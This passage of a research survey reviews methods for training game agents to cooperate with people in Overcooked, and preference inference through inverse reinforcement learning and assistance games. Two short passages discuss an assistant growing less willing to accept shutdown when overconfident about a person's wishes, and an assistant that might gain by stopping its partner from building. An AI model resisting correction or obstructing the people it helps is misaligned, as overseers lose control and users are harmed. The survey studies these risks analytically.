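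The strongest competing method in the study by Jha and colleagues was E3T, which Yan, Guo and colleagues published in 2023. E3T provides varied partners without training a pool of them. The agent plays with a copy of itself that sometimes makes a random move, and it also learns to predict what its partner will do. Jha and colleagues set the randomness to 0.5, which they describe as consistent with the original design.

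Eighty people played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Cross-Environment Cooperation scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (*p* < .001) but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchen. In 100 newly generated kitchens, E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero even with partners trained by the same method.

People nevertheless rated Cross-Environment Cooperation as the better partner. It had the best ratings for adapting to the player and for being enjoyable to work with, and it collided with people least. People rated a version with some extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (*p* < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent gives way to people even when this lowers the score, and that it may lose points by adapting to people who play badly. If they are right, a team's score does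 not fully measure how well an agent cooperates.

The extra training involved a trade-off. It raised cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens and lowered them in the newly generated ones.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Combining the two kinds of variety was difficult at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's unreliable partners to their training across kitchens, the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the combination of changing kitchens and random moves made learning too noisy, and that a larger network with longer training might have learned despite the noise.

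Zhang and colleagues later reported a combination that worked, called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained eight partners by self-play across generated kitchens and set two aside for testing. They then trained a new agent, also across generated kitchens, with a pool of early, middle and late checkpoints from the other six.

They also gave the agent a second task, predicting what the kitchen would look like one step later. The partner changes the kitchen too, so the agent can predict well only if it anticipates the partner's move. Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed this task.

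Training with varied partners can help, as in a simple foraging game where two players earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions, but when their partners were also new, they earned only about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. This differs from Jha and colleagues' small game, where varying the grid was nearly enough. One possible reason is that some arbitrary rules, such as "always choose the left-hand goal", work in every layout, so varying the layout does not discourage them.

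Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored higher on average, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating, than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Cross-Environment Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation had not trained in these kitchens, but the other four agents had. The researchers did not test E3T, although it had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier study.

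This success probably came more from the varied kitchens and the prediction task than from variety among the partners. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each pool act in the same situation, their own pool scored 0.30, about the same as the Fictitious Co-Play pool (0.31) and below CoMeDi's (0.43).

The agent also appears to work out how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier given the agent's internal state could tell early, middle and late partners apart better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. It tends to use the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, since the partner can be expected to add the last onion, but with a weak partner it tends to complete the other pot, which secures at least one soup.

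### Making partners avoid parts of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, obtained some of the effect of varied kitchens without changing the kitchen. They choose one or more situations from earlier play and penalise the partner for coming near them. A cook who loses points near one stretch of counter, for example, will find another way to do the job. The partner's reward becomes

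*r* − α Σ 1/(*d* + ε)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *d* is the distance between the new situation and a blocked one, and α sets the size of the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The sum covers all the blocked situations, usually just one.

The main agent receives the ordinary reward and no information about what is blocked. It practises half the time with a copy of itself and half with partners that avoid whatever is blocked. Because blocking an essential step, such as picking up a dish, would make a partner useless, the method estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually stops using the most damaging blocks.

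Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four players must each reach a different goal, and they can divide the four goals among themselves in 24 ways. The new method scored an average of 957 with separately trained partners, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play, the next best method.

In Counter Circuit, it averaged 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play. Without the blocked partners, its score fell to 38, the same as E3T's. The method also uses E3T's random moves and partner prediction, so the blocked partners seem to account for nearly all of its improvement over E3T. Blocked partners vary more purposefully than partners that make random moves, because each still tries to complete the task.

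The researchers then tested seven methods with 40 people. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five standard kitchens, and it had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The other methods included E3T, Cross-Environment Cooperation and a version of Liang and colleagues' GAMMA that was apparently trained without human data.

The size of the lead is uncertain. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but used the published implementations of the other methods. They also trained E3T and Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, while Jha and colleagues had used 3 billion.

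### What a little human data adds

Liang and colleagues provide the main evidence that human data is still useful. Their model, GAMMA, generates partners with different styles. It can work from simulated games alone or be steered towards human styles of play. To steer it, they average the styles in recorded human games and sample new partners around that average. They also adjust part of the model to fit the human games.

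Their study with 80 people allows a direct comparison between the two sources of partners. The scores below are averages with human players.

| Agent | Human data | Counter Circuit | Harder kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from MEP games | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone-trained agent | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
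| GAMMA, from human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, from MEP games, steered by human data | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The steered version scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from their own scores are about 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen. The 9% lead was not statistically significant (*p* = .43).

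The fairest test of the human data compares the two versions of GAMMA that started from the same MEP games. Steering with human data added 10 points in Counter Circuit and about 5 in the harder kitchen. The researchers did not report a significance test for this comparison. Judging by the standard errors, the first difference is probably real and the second could easily be chance. Human data seems to help, but a good model of simulated partners came close without it.

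The clone may have succeeded in the harder kitchen because the two recipes there allow more ways to play, and a pool of partners may leave out the ones people choose. Knowing which strategies people use should matter more as the number of possible strategies grows, though two kitchens are not enough to establish this.

Training on a small amount of human data can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues adjusted the whole model, instead of only part of it, to the human games. This agent scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the harder kitchen, where the partly adjusted version scored 104. They attribute the low score to overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of a few recordings. Simulations suggested that a stronger constraint during training would largely fix the problem.

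### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent trained with many kinds of partner can still be slow to recognise which kind it is working with. Liang and colleagues briefly tried giving their agent an estimate of its partner's style, but performance was unstable. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more reliable approach called TALENTS.

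They trained a model similar to GAMMA on simulated games and sorted the styles it found into groups. Their agent then learned a suitable response to each group. During a game, every group predicts the partner's next action, and the agent uses the response for the group with the highest weight. After each action, it updates the weights in two steps:

*w* ← *w* · *p*^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

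*w* ← (1 − α) *w* + α/*K*

Here *p* is the probability that the group had assigned to the partner's actual action, η sets how fast the agent learns, and *K* is the number of groups.

Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5 each, and the partner fetches a dish. This action had a probability of 0.6 under the first group and 0.1 under the second. With η = 1, the first step changes the weights to about 0.86 and 0.14. With α = 0.1, the second step moves them to 0.82 and 0.18. The second step keeps every weight above a minimum, so the agent can adapt quickly if the partner starts to play differently. When Li and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a game, an agent without the second step failed to adjust and scored lower afterwards.

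The researchers compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a plain best response to a pool of partners, using a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. They slowed the agents to roughly human speed. They recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with every agent, and excluded inactive players from the analysis. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response, but the researchers did not report a significant advantage over GAMMA in these ratings.

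None of the three agents used human data, so the study cannot show whether such data is necessary. It does suggest that how an agent uses its knowledge of partners during a game matters, as well as where that knowledge comes from. But TALENTS can only choose among responses it learned in training, so a person who plays in a new way will get the closest of those responses. With simulated partners, TALENTS also did worse than the plain best response in Forced Coordination, where the two cooks' jobs are fixed and there is little strategy to infer.

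### Why the studies disagree

The table lists tests with people. The number in brackets is how many took part.

| Method | Human data | Tests with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone-trained agent | Yes | Carroll and colleagues (60), Strouse and colleagues (114), Liang and colleagues (80) | Better than self-play; worse than Fictitious Co-Play in one study and better in another |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | Strouse and colleagues (114), Liang and colleagues (80), Jha and colleagues (80), Zhang and colleagues (73), Kang and colleagues (40) | Best in the first study; behind the new method in each later one |
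| CoMeDi | No | Sarkar and colleagues (25), Liang and colleagues (80), Zhang and colleagues (73) | Better than self-play; poor with two recipes |
| E3T | No | Jha and colleagues (80), Kang and colleagues (40) | Higher score than Cross-Environment Cooperation in the first study; behind State-Blocked Coordination in the second |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | No | Jha and colleagues (80), Zhang and colleagues (73), Kang and colleagues (40) | Good ratings; behind the two newest methods on score |
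| Cross-Environment Co-Play | No | Zhang and colleagues (73) | Highest score of six methods |
| State-Blocked Coordination | No | Kang and colleagues (40) | Highest score of seven methods |
| GAMMA, steered by human data | Yes | Liang and colleagues (80) | Highest score of nine agents, but not clearly ahead of a clone-trained agent in one kitchen |
| TALENTS | No | Li and colleagues (119) | Higher score than GAMMA without human data |

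Results differ most for Fictitious Co-Play. It beat a clone-trained agent in Strouse and colleagues' study, but scored only half as much as one in Counter Circuit in Liang and colleagues' study. The teams built both agents differently. Liang and colleagues had 15 recorded games of Counter Circuit instead of five, which probably gave them a better clone. They also used eight self-play agents for the pool instead of 32. The smaller pool is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same reduction lowered Strouse and colleagues' score with their proxy by only 1.5 deliveries.

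Strouse and colleagues also trained one agent for all five kitchens, so it had some variety of tasks as well as partners. Jha and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, tested versions that each learned a single kitchen. Some of the original agent's success may therefore have come from training on several kitchens.

Cross-Environment Co-Play and State-Blocked Coordination have the best results among the methods without human data, but the studies that introduced them did not test a clone-trained agent or the steered version of GAMMA with people. A direct comparison would need to give the methods that use human data more than a handful of recorded games, and use a kitchen with enough strategies for people's choices among them to matter.

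## Training with partners that have preferences of their own

Strouse and colleagues noted that the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool all pursue the game's reward, whereas people may want other things too. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a training method to address this problem.

### A kitchen with onions and tomatoes

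Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato. Players can make a soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, but a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

When the researchers trained a Fictitious Co-Play pool in this kitchen, every partner learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent never practised with a partner that preferred tomatoes. If a person starts a tomato soup, the agent adds onions and spoils it. A larger pool would probably not help, because the game's reward would lead the new partners to make onion soup too.

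### Two reward functions

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each simulated partner its own utility function *U*, which is hidden from the agent. The agent still receives the game's reward *R*.

Let *J*(π, σ | *R*) be the average total of *R* when the agent follows policy π and the partner follows policy σ. The two train together, and the aim is an equilibrium:

*J*(π, σ | *R*) ≥ *J*(π′, σ | *R*) for every other agent policy π′

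*J*(π, σ | *U*) ≥ *J*(π, σ′ | *U*) for every other partner policy σ′

In principle, *U* could be any function of the situation and the players' actions. The researchers limit it to a weighted sum of events in the game:

*U* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₘφₘ

Each φ is 1 when a particular event happens, such as someone putting an onion in a pot, and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. The sum can also include the game's own reward, with a weight of 0 or 1.

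Suppose a partner has a weight of 10 for picking up a tomato, 10 for putting one in a pot, −10 for putting an onion in a pot and 1 for the game's reward. Making and delivering a tomato soup is worth 3 × (10 + 10) + 20 = 80 to this partner. An onion soup is worth 3 × (−10) + 20 = −10, so the partner will avoid making one even though the game rewards it.

To build the pool, Yu and colleagues drew 36 sets of weights at random from short lists of values and trained a partner for each. Many of these partners behaved alike, because different weights can lead to the same policy. The researchers measured the variety in a set *S* of partners as

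*D*(*S*) = Σ Σ *c*ₖ |*n*ᵢₖ − *n*ⱼₖ|

The first sum covers all pairs of partners *i* and *j* in the set, and the second covers all events *k*. The number *n*ᵢₖ is how often event *k* happens, on average, in partner *i*'s games. The factor *c*ₖ keeps frequent events from dominating. The researchers started with one random partner and repeatedly added whichever partner raised *D* the most, until they had 18.

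They combined these with 18 MEP partners, which pursue the game's reward, and trained a new agent as a best response to all 36, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The new agent maximises *R*, not *U*, so it does not try to satisfy its partner's preferences. If a partner insists on tomatoes, the agent learns to help make tomato soup because that earns points.

Without filtering, the pool grew to 54 partners, but the agent's score with human proxies in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89. Replacing the MEP partners with more partners with hidden utilities also lowered the score, to between 94 and 100.

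### What the lemma guarantees

Yu and colleagues support their method with a lemma: for any fixed policy a person might follow, there is a hidden utility that makes this policy part of an equilibrium. A fixed policy depends only on the current state of the game, so the lemma does not cover people who change their behaviour as they get to know the agent.

Under the definition of equilibrium in the paper's main text, the lemma is true but nearly trivial. If *U* is zero everywhere, every policy earns the partner zero, so the partner cannot gain by abandoning the person's policy, whatever that policy is. Both equilibrium conditions then hold as long as the agent plays a best response to that policy. But zero utility fits someone who cooks tomatoes and someone who stands still equally well, so it cannot be used to generate either behavior.

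The proof in the appendix rules out this solution by changing the players' objectives. It adds a bonus of α times the entropy of a player's policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. If the utility is zero, the partner's only best response is now to choose every action with equal probability. To obtain any other policy, the proof derives a utility from the policy itself. For a game that lasts a single step, the derivation gives

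*U*(*s*, *a*) = α log σ(*a* | *s*) + *b*(*s*)

where *b*(*s*) can be any number that does not depend on the action. Suppose a person takes a tomato with probability 0.8 and an onion with probability 0.2. With α = 1 and *b* = 0, the tomato has a utility of −0.22 and the onion −1.61. A partner that maximises this utility plus the bonus will also choose the tomato 80% of the time. Longer games need extra terms for the value of the situations that follow.

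This version is substantive because the person's policy is now the only best response to the agent's, but it applies to a different game from the one the main text defines. It also requires knowing the person's policy in advance, since the utility is little more than a restatement of that policy. An action the person never takes would need a utility of minus infinity, but the appendix assumes that rewards are bounded.

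The paper's theorem has a similar weakness. It states that some distribution of hidden utilities would let an agent do almost as well with people as any agent could, but the proof constructs this distribution from the true distribution of human policies, which nobody knows.

The method relies on a weighted sum of a few kitchen events being able to reproduce what people do, and neither result implies that it can. In Distant Tomato, the researchers sampled 36 of the about 35,000 combinations of weights that their lists allow. Only experiments can show whether such a sample prepares an agent to work with people.

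### Results with scripted partners and people

Yu and colleagues compared their agent with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and Trajectory Diversity, another method that rewards training partners for differing from one another. They tested the agents with human proxies, real people and scripted partners that had strong preferences. The table gives average scores, and scores with people are averaged over the two starting positions.

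| Partner and kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that only adds tomatoes, Distant Tomato | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Script that adds tomatoes and delivers soups, Distant Tomato | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| People, Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
| People, Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
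| People, Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| People, Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| People, Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The flaw is clear with the script that only adds tomatoes. The three older methods score almost nothing with it, while Hidden-Utility Self-Play does well. None of the scripts was in the training pool, and the researchers checked that the scripts behaved differently from the training partners. But a script with one fixed preference is the kind of partner the method assumes.

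In Distant Tomato, the agents also got a direct hint during training, as they received extra points for continuing a tomato soup and lost points for starting one. The researchers halved these bonuses and penalties during training but did not remove them. The other methods apparently had the same hint, but it was of little use to agents whose partners never started a tomato soup. The result shows that partners who like tomatoes are needed, but not that they would have been enough without the hint.

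Human proxies were available only for the three kitchens without tomatoes. With these proxies as partners, the new agent did slightly better than MEP in one kitchen and equally well in the other two. Yu and colleagues point out that the proxies show a narrower range of behaviour than the people whose games they were trained on.

For the study with people, the researchers recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each kitchen, and slowed the agents to roughly human speed. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. They then played 24 games, trying to score as many points as possible.

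In the two easiest kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all agents scored about the same. The new agent led by about one soup per game in Counter Circuit and by about three in Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes. Yu and colleagues report no significance tests, but each agent played about 72 games per kitchen, so the lead in Many Orders is unlikely to be due to chance.

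The new agent had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that was meant to show its advantage, though the differences are small compared with the variation between games. The agent still behaved as intended. It spoiled a tomato soup 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others, and it was the only one that ever added a tomato to help finish a tomato soup. But the volunteers were now playing for points, and onion soup earns more, so an agent that goes along with a person's preference for tomatoes can earn fewer points than one that ignores it. Some volunteers probably gave up on tomatoes when their partner kept cooking onions, which would have raised the score.

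The rankings from free play are therefore better evidence about preferences. Volunteers ranked the new agent above all the others in four kitchens, including Distant Tomato, but preferred MEP in Coordination Ring.

### Independent comparisons

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests agents with partners that have their own preferences. The partners were generated much as in Yu and colleagues' work, but with safeguards against very odd behaviour. Every partner also pursues the game's reward, has preferences about at most three events, and must be able to deliver at least one soup.

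Wang and colleagues also chose among the partners differently, selecting those whose best responses differed and not just their behaviour. For each partner σ, they measured an agent π by

*J*(π, σ) / *J*(BR(σ), σ)

where BR(σ) is an approximate best response to that partner. An agent that scores 60 with a partner gets 0.5 if the best response scores 120. This measure does not penalise an agent for having a weak partner.

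Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in 48% of the Overcooked comparisons and MEP in 30%. These comparisons favoured Hidden-Utility Self-Play, because the test partners were built in nearly the same way as its training partners. In a football game with three cooperating players, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 0.80, about level with Trajectory Diversity (0.81), Fictitious Co-Play (0.78) and MEP (0.78).

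A study with 145 people avoids this problem. Of the five agents it tested, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored highest in Counter Circuit but came third in Coordination Ring, behind MEP and Fictitious Co-Play. This result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the method helps most in kitchens that allow more ways to cooperate.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found weaker results for Hidden-Utility Self-Play in a study with 36 students. The method had the highest average score in Forced Coordination, 60.6, slightly ahead of COLE (56.9), which keeps adding new partners during training. In Counter Circuit, Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged only 41.1, behind COLE (76.2) and MEP (50.0).

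Biswas and colleagues also counted how often an agent ignored a person's attempt to coordinate, for example by not picking up an onion that the person had left on the counter. In Counter Circuit, the Hidden-Utility agent ignored about 81% of these attempts, MEP 82%, COLE 70% and Fictitious Co-Play 98%. Some of the onions may not have been meant for the agent, so these figures probably overstate how often the agents failed to help.

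With a scripted partner that kept passing onions across the counter, however, the Hidden-Utility agent scored zero. In the earlier study by Yu and colleagues, the agent was the best of the four at passing onions with people, and it averaged about 148 with a similar scripted partner. The agents in the two studies may have come from different training runs or played different roles. Either way, training with random preferences does not reliably produce an agent that responds to this kind of cooperation.

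### Preferences or simply more variety

The success in Many Orders may have little to do with unusual preferences. Yu and colleagues observed that the other agents mostly ignored the middle pot, even when the person tried to use it. Their agent took 5.6 soups per game from it, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the others. Using this third pot is simply good play, and the agent may have learned it because its training partners led it into a wider range of situations.

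Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *OvercookedV2*. They attribute most coordination failures in Overcooked to agents encountering too few situations in training, and conclude that the original game is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. If they are right, a partner that strongly prefers moving dishes around could be useful even if no person plays that way. Comparing random utilities with utilities estimated from human games would help distinguish the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues did not do this.

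In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained a single policy that receives reward weights as an input, instead of a separate partner for each set of weights. Each player got the game's reward plus a personal bonus or penalty, set by the weights, for delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot and putting soup in a dish. The weights changed at random from game to game, so the policy learned to play with copies of itself that had different preferences. In a study with 59 people, the policy improved on ordinary self-play. Because the weights have a clear meaning, people can also set them to tell the agent which jobs to do. McDonald and Gonzalez did not compare their method with Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

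Researchers still use partners with preferences to test agents. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents with 12 such partners in settings where an agent loses sight of its partner. Their agent, which estimates where the partner is and what it will do next, scored highest in all four layouts. In one layout, it scored 125.8, while the next best method scored 77.3. The comparison did not include Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

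Zhang and colleagues also left it out of their study with 73 people, and they trained their own agent with partners that all pursued the game's reward. Their two test kitchens had only onions, so their agent's high score in them isn't evidence that it would avoid spoiling someone's tomato soup.

### Hand-picked events and partners that do not adapt

The designer has to choose the events before training starts. Yu and colleagues could include tomatoes because they knew people might prefer them. Their list has no event for waiting or for getting in someone's way, so it cannot represent a person who dislikes being crowded. Wang and colleagues added an event for standing still, but they too say the events need careful design and no list is likely to be complete. The problem is worse outside a simple game, where people may care about many things the designer has not thought of.

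Random weights also do not reflect how common each preference is. In Distant Tomato, for example, some partners could receive a bonus for ruining a soup. Yu and colleagues suggest using human data to choose more realistic utilities, though this would give up some of the advantage of training without such data.

The method also needs more computation than Fictitious Co-Play. With the settings in the paper's appendix, building the pool and training the final agent takes about 520 million time steps per kitchen, compared with about 220 million for the researchers' version of Fictitious Co-Play. The filter discards half of the partners with hidden utilities. Training was unstable unless the agent practised in many games at once, so the researchers ran 300 in parallel.

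Finally, like Carroll and colleagues' clone, these partners do not adapt to the agent. A simulated partner that prefers tomatoes keeps cooking them whatever the agent does, whereas a person might switch to onions after two spoiled soups or try to show the agent what to do.

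## Inferring what a person wants from imperfect choices

Hidden-Utility Self-Play prepares an agent for many kinds of partner by drawing preferences at random, but it does not infer what any particular person wants. Other methods estimate a person's utility function from their choices and use the estimate to decide how to help. Because people make mistakes, these methods need an assumption about how closely people's choices match what they want.

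### The noisily rational model

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. If *U*(*a*) is the utility of action *a*, the probability that a person chooses it is

*P*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*))

The sum is over all available actions *b*. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at very high β the person almost always picks the best one. Many papers call this model "Boltzmann rationality", after a similar formula in physics.

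Suppose an agent in Overcooked knows that its partner is one of two types. A tomato-lover gives tomato soup a utility of 2 and onion soup a utility of 1, and an onion-lover does the reverse. With β = 1, the tomato-lover chooses tomato soup with probability *e*²/(*e*² + *e*) = 0.73, and the onion-lover chooses it with probability 0.27. Each tomato choice multiplies the odds that the partner is a tomato-lover by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If the agent starts at 50%, its belief rises to 73% after one tomato choice, 88% after two and 95% after three. With β = 5, each tomato choice multiplies the odds by about 148, so a single one raises the belief from 50% to 99.3%.

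The formula comes from the study of choice in psychology and economics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the economic version to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In this version, people make no mistakes. They choose the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) + ε(*a*), where ε(*a*) represents reasons the researcher cannot see. If these hidden reasons vary independently according to a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow exactly the formula above. The formula therefore fits equally well whether an apparent error is a real mistake or a sensible choice made for a reason the observer missed.

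In a longer task, an action's value also depends on what it leads to. Fetching a dish has no value in itself, but it lets the cook serve soup. Researchers therefore replace *U*(*a*) with *Q*(*s*, *a*), the immediate reward of taking action *a* in situation *s* plus the expected value of everything that follows.

### When the agent expects too few mistakes

If β is too high, the agent draws too strong a conclusion from each choice. Suppose the partner is an onion-lover whose true β is 1. This partner has a 27% chance of choosing tomato soup first. If so, an agent that assumes β = 5 becomes 99.3% sure that the partner is a tomato-lover. An onion choice then brings that belief back to 50%, and a second onion choice makes the agent 99.3% sure that the partner is an onion-lover.

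With enough choices, an agent that assumes the wrong β will still work out which soup the person prefers, but it may misjudge how much they prefer it. If someone chooses tomato soup 73% of the time, the formula implies a difference in utility of 1/β, so the agent infers a difference of 1 if it assumes β = 1, but only 0.2 if it assumes β = 5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that if a person fits the formula but has a different β from the one assumed, the error only rescales the inferred utilities. This is harmless when the agent is comparing soups with each other, but it matters when the agent has to weigh a preference against something measured on another scale, such as the time it takes to fetch tomatoes.

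A β that is too low makes the agent learn slowly, and at β = 0 it learns nothing. But in simulated grid mazes, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it better to underestimate a demonstrator's rationality slightly than to overestimate it, especially when there were few demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also got the best results in simulation with an intermediate value. If a robot expects perfect behaviour, many different utility functions predict the same route through a maze, so the robot cannot tell them apart from that route. Mistakes can be informative. A person who always chooses tomato soup reveals only that they prefer it, while one who chooses it 73% of the time also reveals roughly how strongly they prefer it.

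### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the reward function that a person seems to be pursuing by observing their behaviour. This reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

A common method describes the person's utility function with a set of unknown numbers θ, such as the weights on tomato soup, onion soup and walking distance. The algorithm starts with a guess for θ and works out how a noisily rational person with those weights would act. It compares the result with the recorded behaviour and adjusts θ to lower the loss

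*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ; θ)

This is the cross-entropy loss used in behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning learns the probability of each action directly, but here the algorithm changes only θ, and a planning procedure turns θ into actions. This can take a lot of computation because the procedure has to solve the planning problem again for each new guess at θ.

An estimate of what someone wants can apply even in situations that the recordings do not cover. If the designers move the pots, a clone may fail, but the person probably still likes tomatoes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car buyers that relied on this. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contained little evidence of how people would respond to a lower tax. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used those estimates to predict the effects of tax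 rates the country had not tried.

Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps. Its researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery. Their model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. The robot also learns little if the person just makes coffee as efficiently as possible. It would learn more if the person taught it, for example by showing it where the spare beans are, and if it asked questions, such as what the buttons do.

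Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an assistance game between a person and a robot. The game starts by drawing θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person sees. Both players then act and receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ), where *a*ₕ is the person's action and *a*ᵣ is the robot's. Both get more reward when the robot knows θ, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it.

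Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies to illustrate how a person can teach a robot what they want. While the robot watches, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 later. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes every demonstration is the choice the person values most in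 itself would misread this behaviour.

The agent's uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask questions. In the soup example, suppose that helping with the soup the person prefers is worth 2 and helping with the other is worth 1. After one tomato choice with β = 1, an agent that starts on tomato soup at once can expect 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73. If it can ask for a penalty of 0.1 and get an honest answer, it can expect 1.9, so it should ask. Watching one more choice would not help, because even an onion choice would only return the agent's belief to 50%, which is no reason to change its plan. Watching two more choices without penalty would raise the expected value to about 1.82, which is better than acting at once but worse than asking. An agent that wrongly assumes β = 5 expects 1.99 from acting at once, so it will not ask, even though acting at once is worth only 1.73 on average.

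Similar reasoning applies to switching a robot off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a robot unsure of a person's utility can have reason to keep its off-switch working if it treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its plan is probably worse than stopping. This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain, so an inflated β could make it less likely to accept correction.

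Assistance games are difficult to solve because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything it might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can base its actions on the current situation and its belief about θ, without keeping the whole history. This makes the problem much easier, but solving it still takes too long to do while the robot is working with someone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a fast, exact solution for cases where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient algorithms with performance guarantees for repeated games, but the guarantees hold only if the person also follows an algorithm.

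### An assistant for building houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The person and the assistant share a reward, gaining 1 for each block they correctly place or remove and losing 1 for each error.

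The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost points. The assistant did slightly better when they rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

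Their own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history of the game, *h*, to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then tries out possible sequences of moves and estimates the reward of each step as

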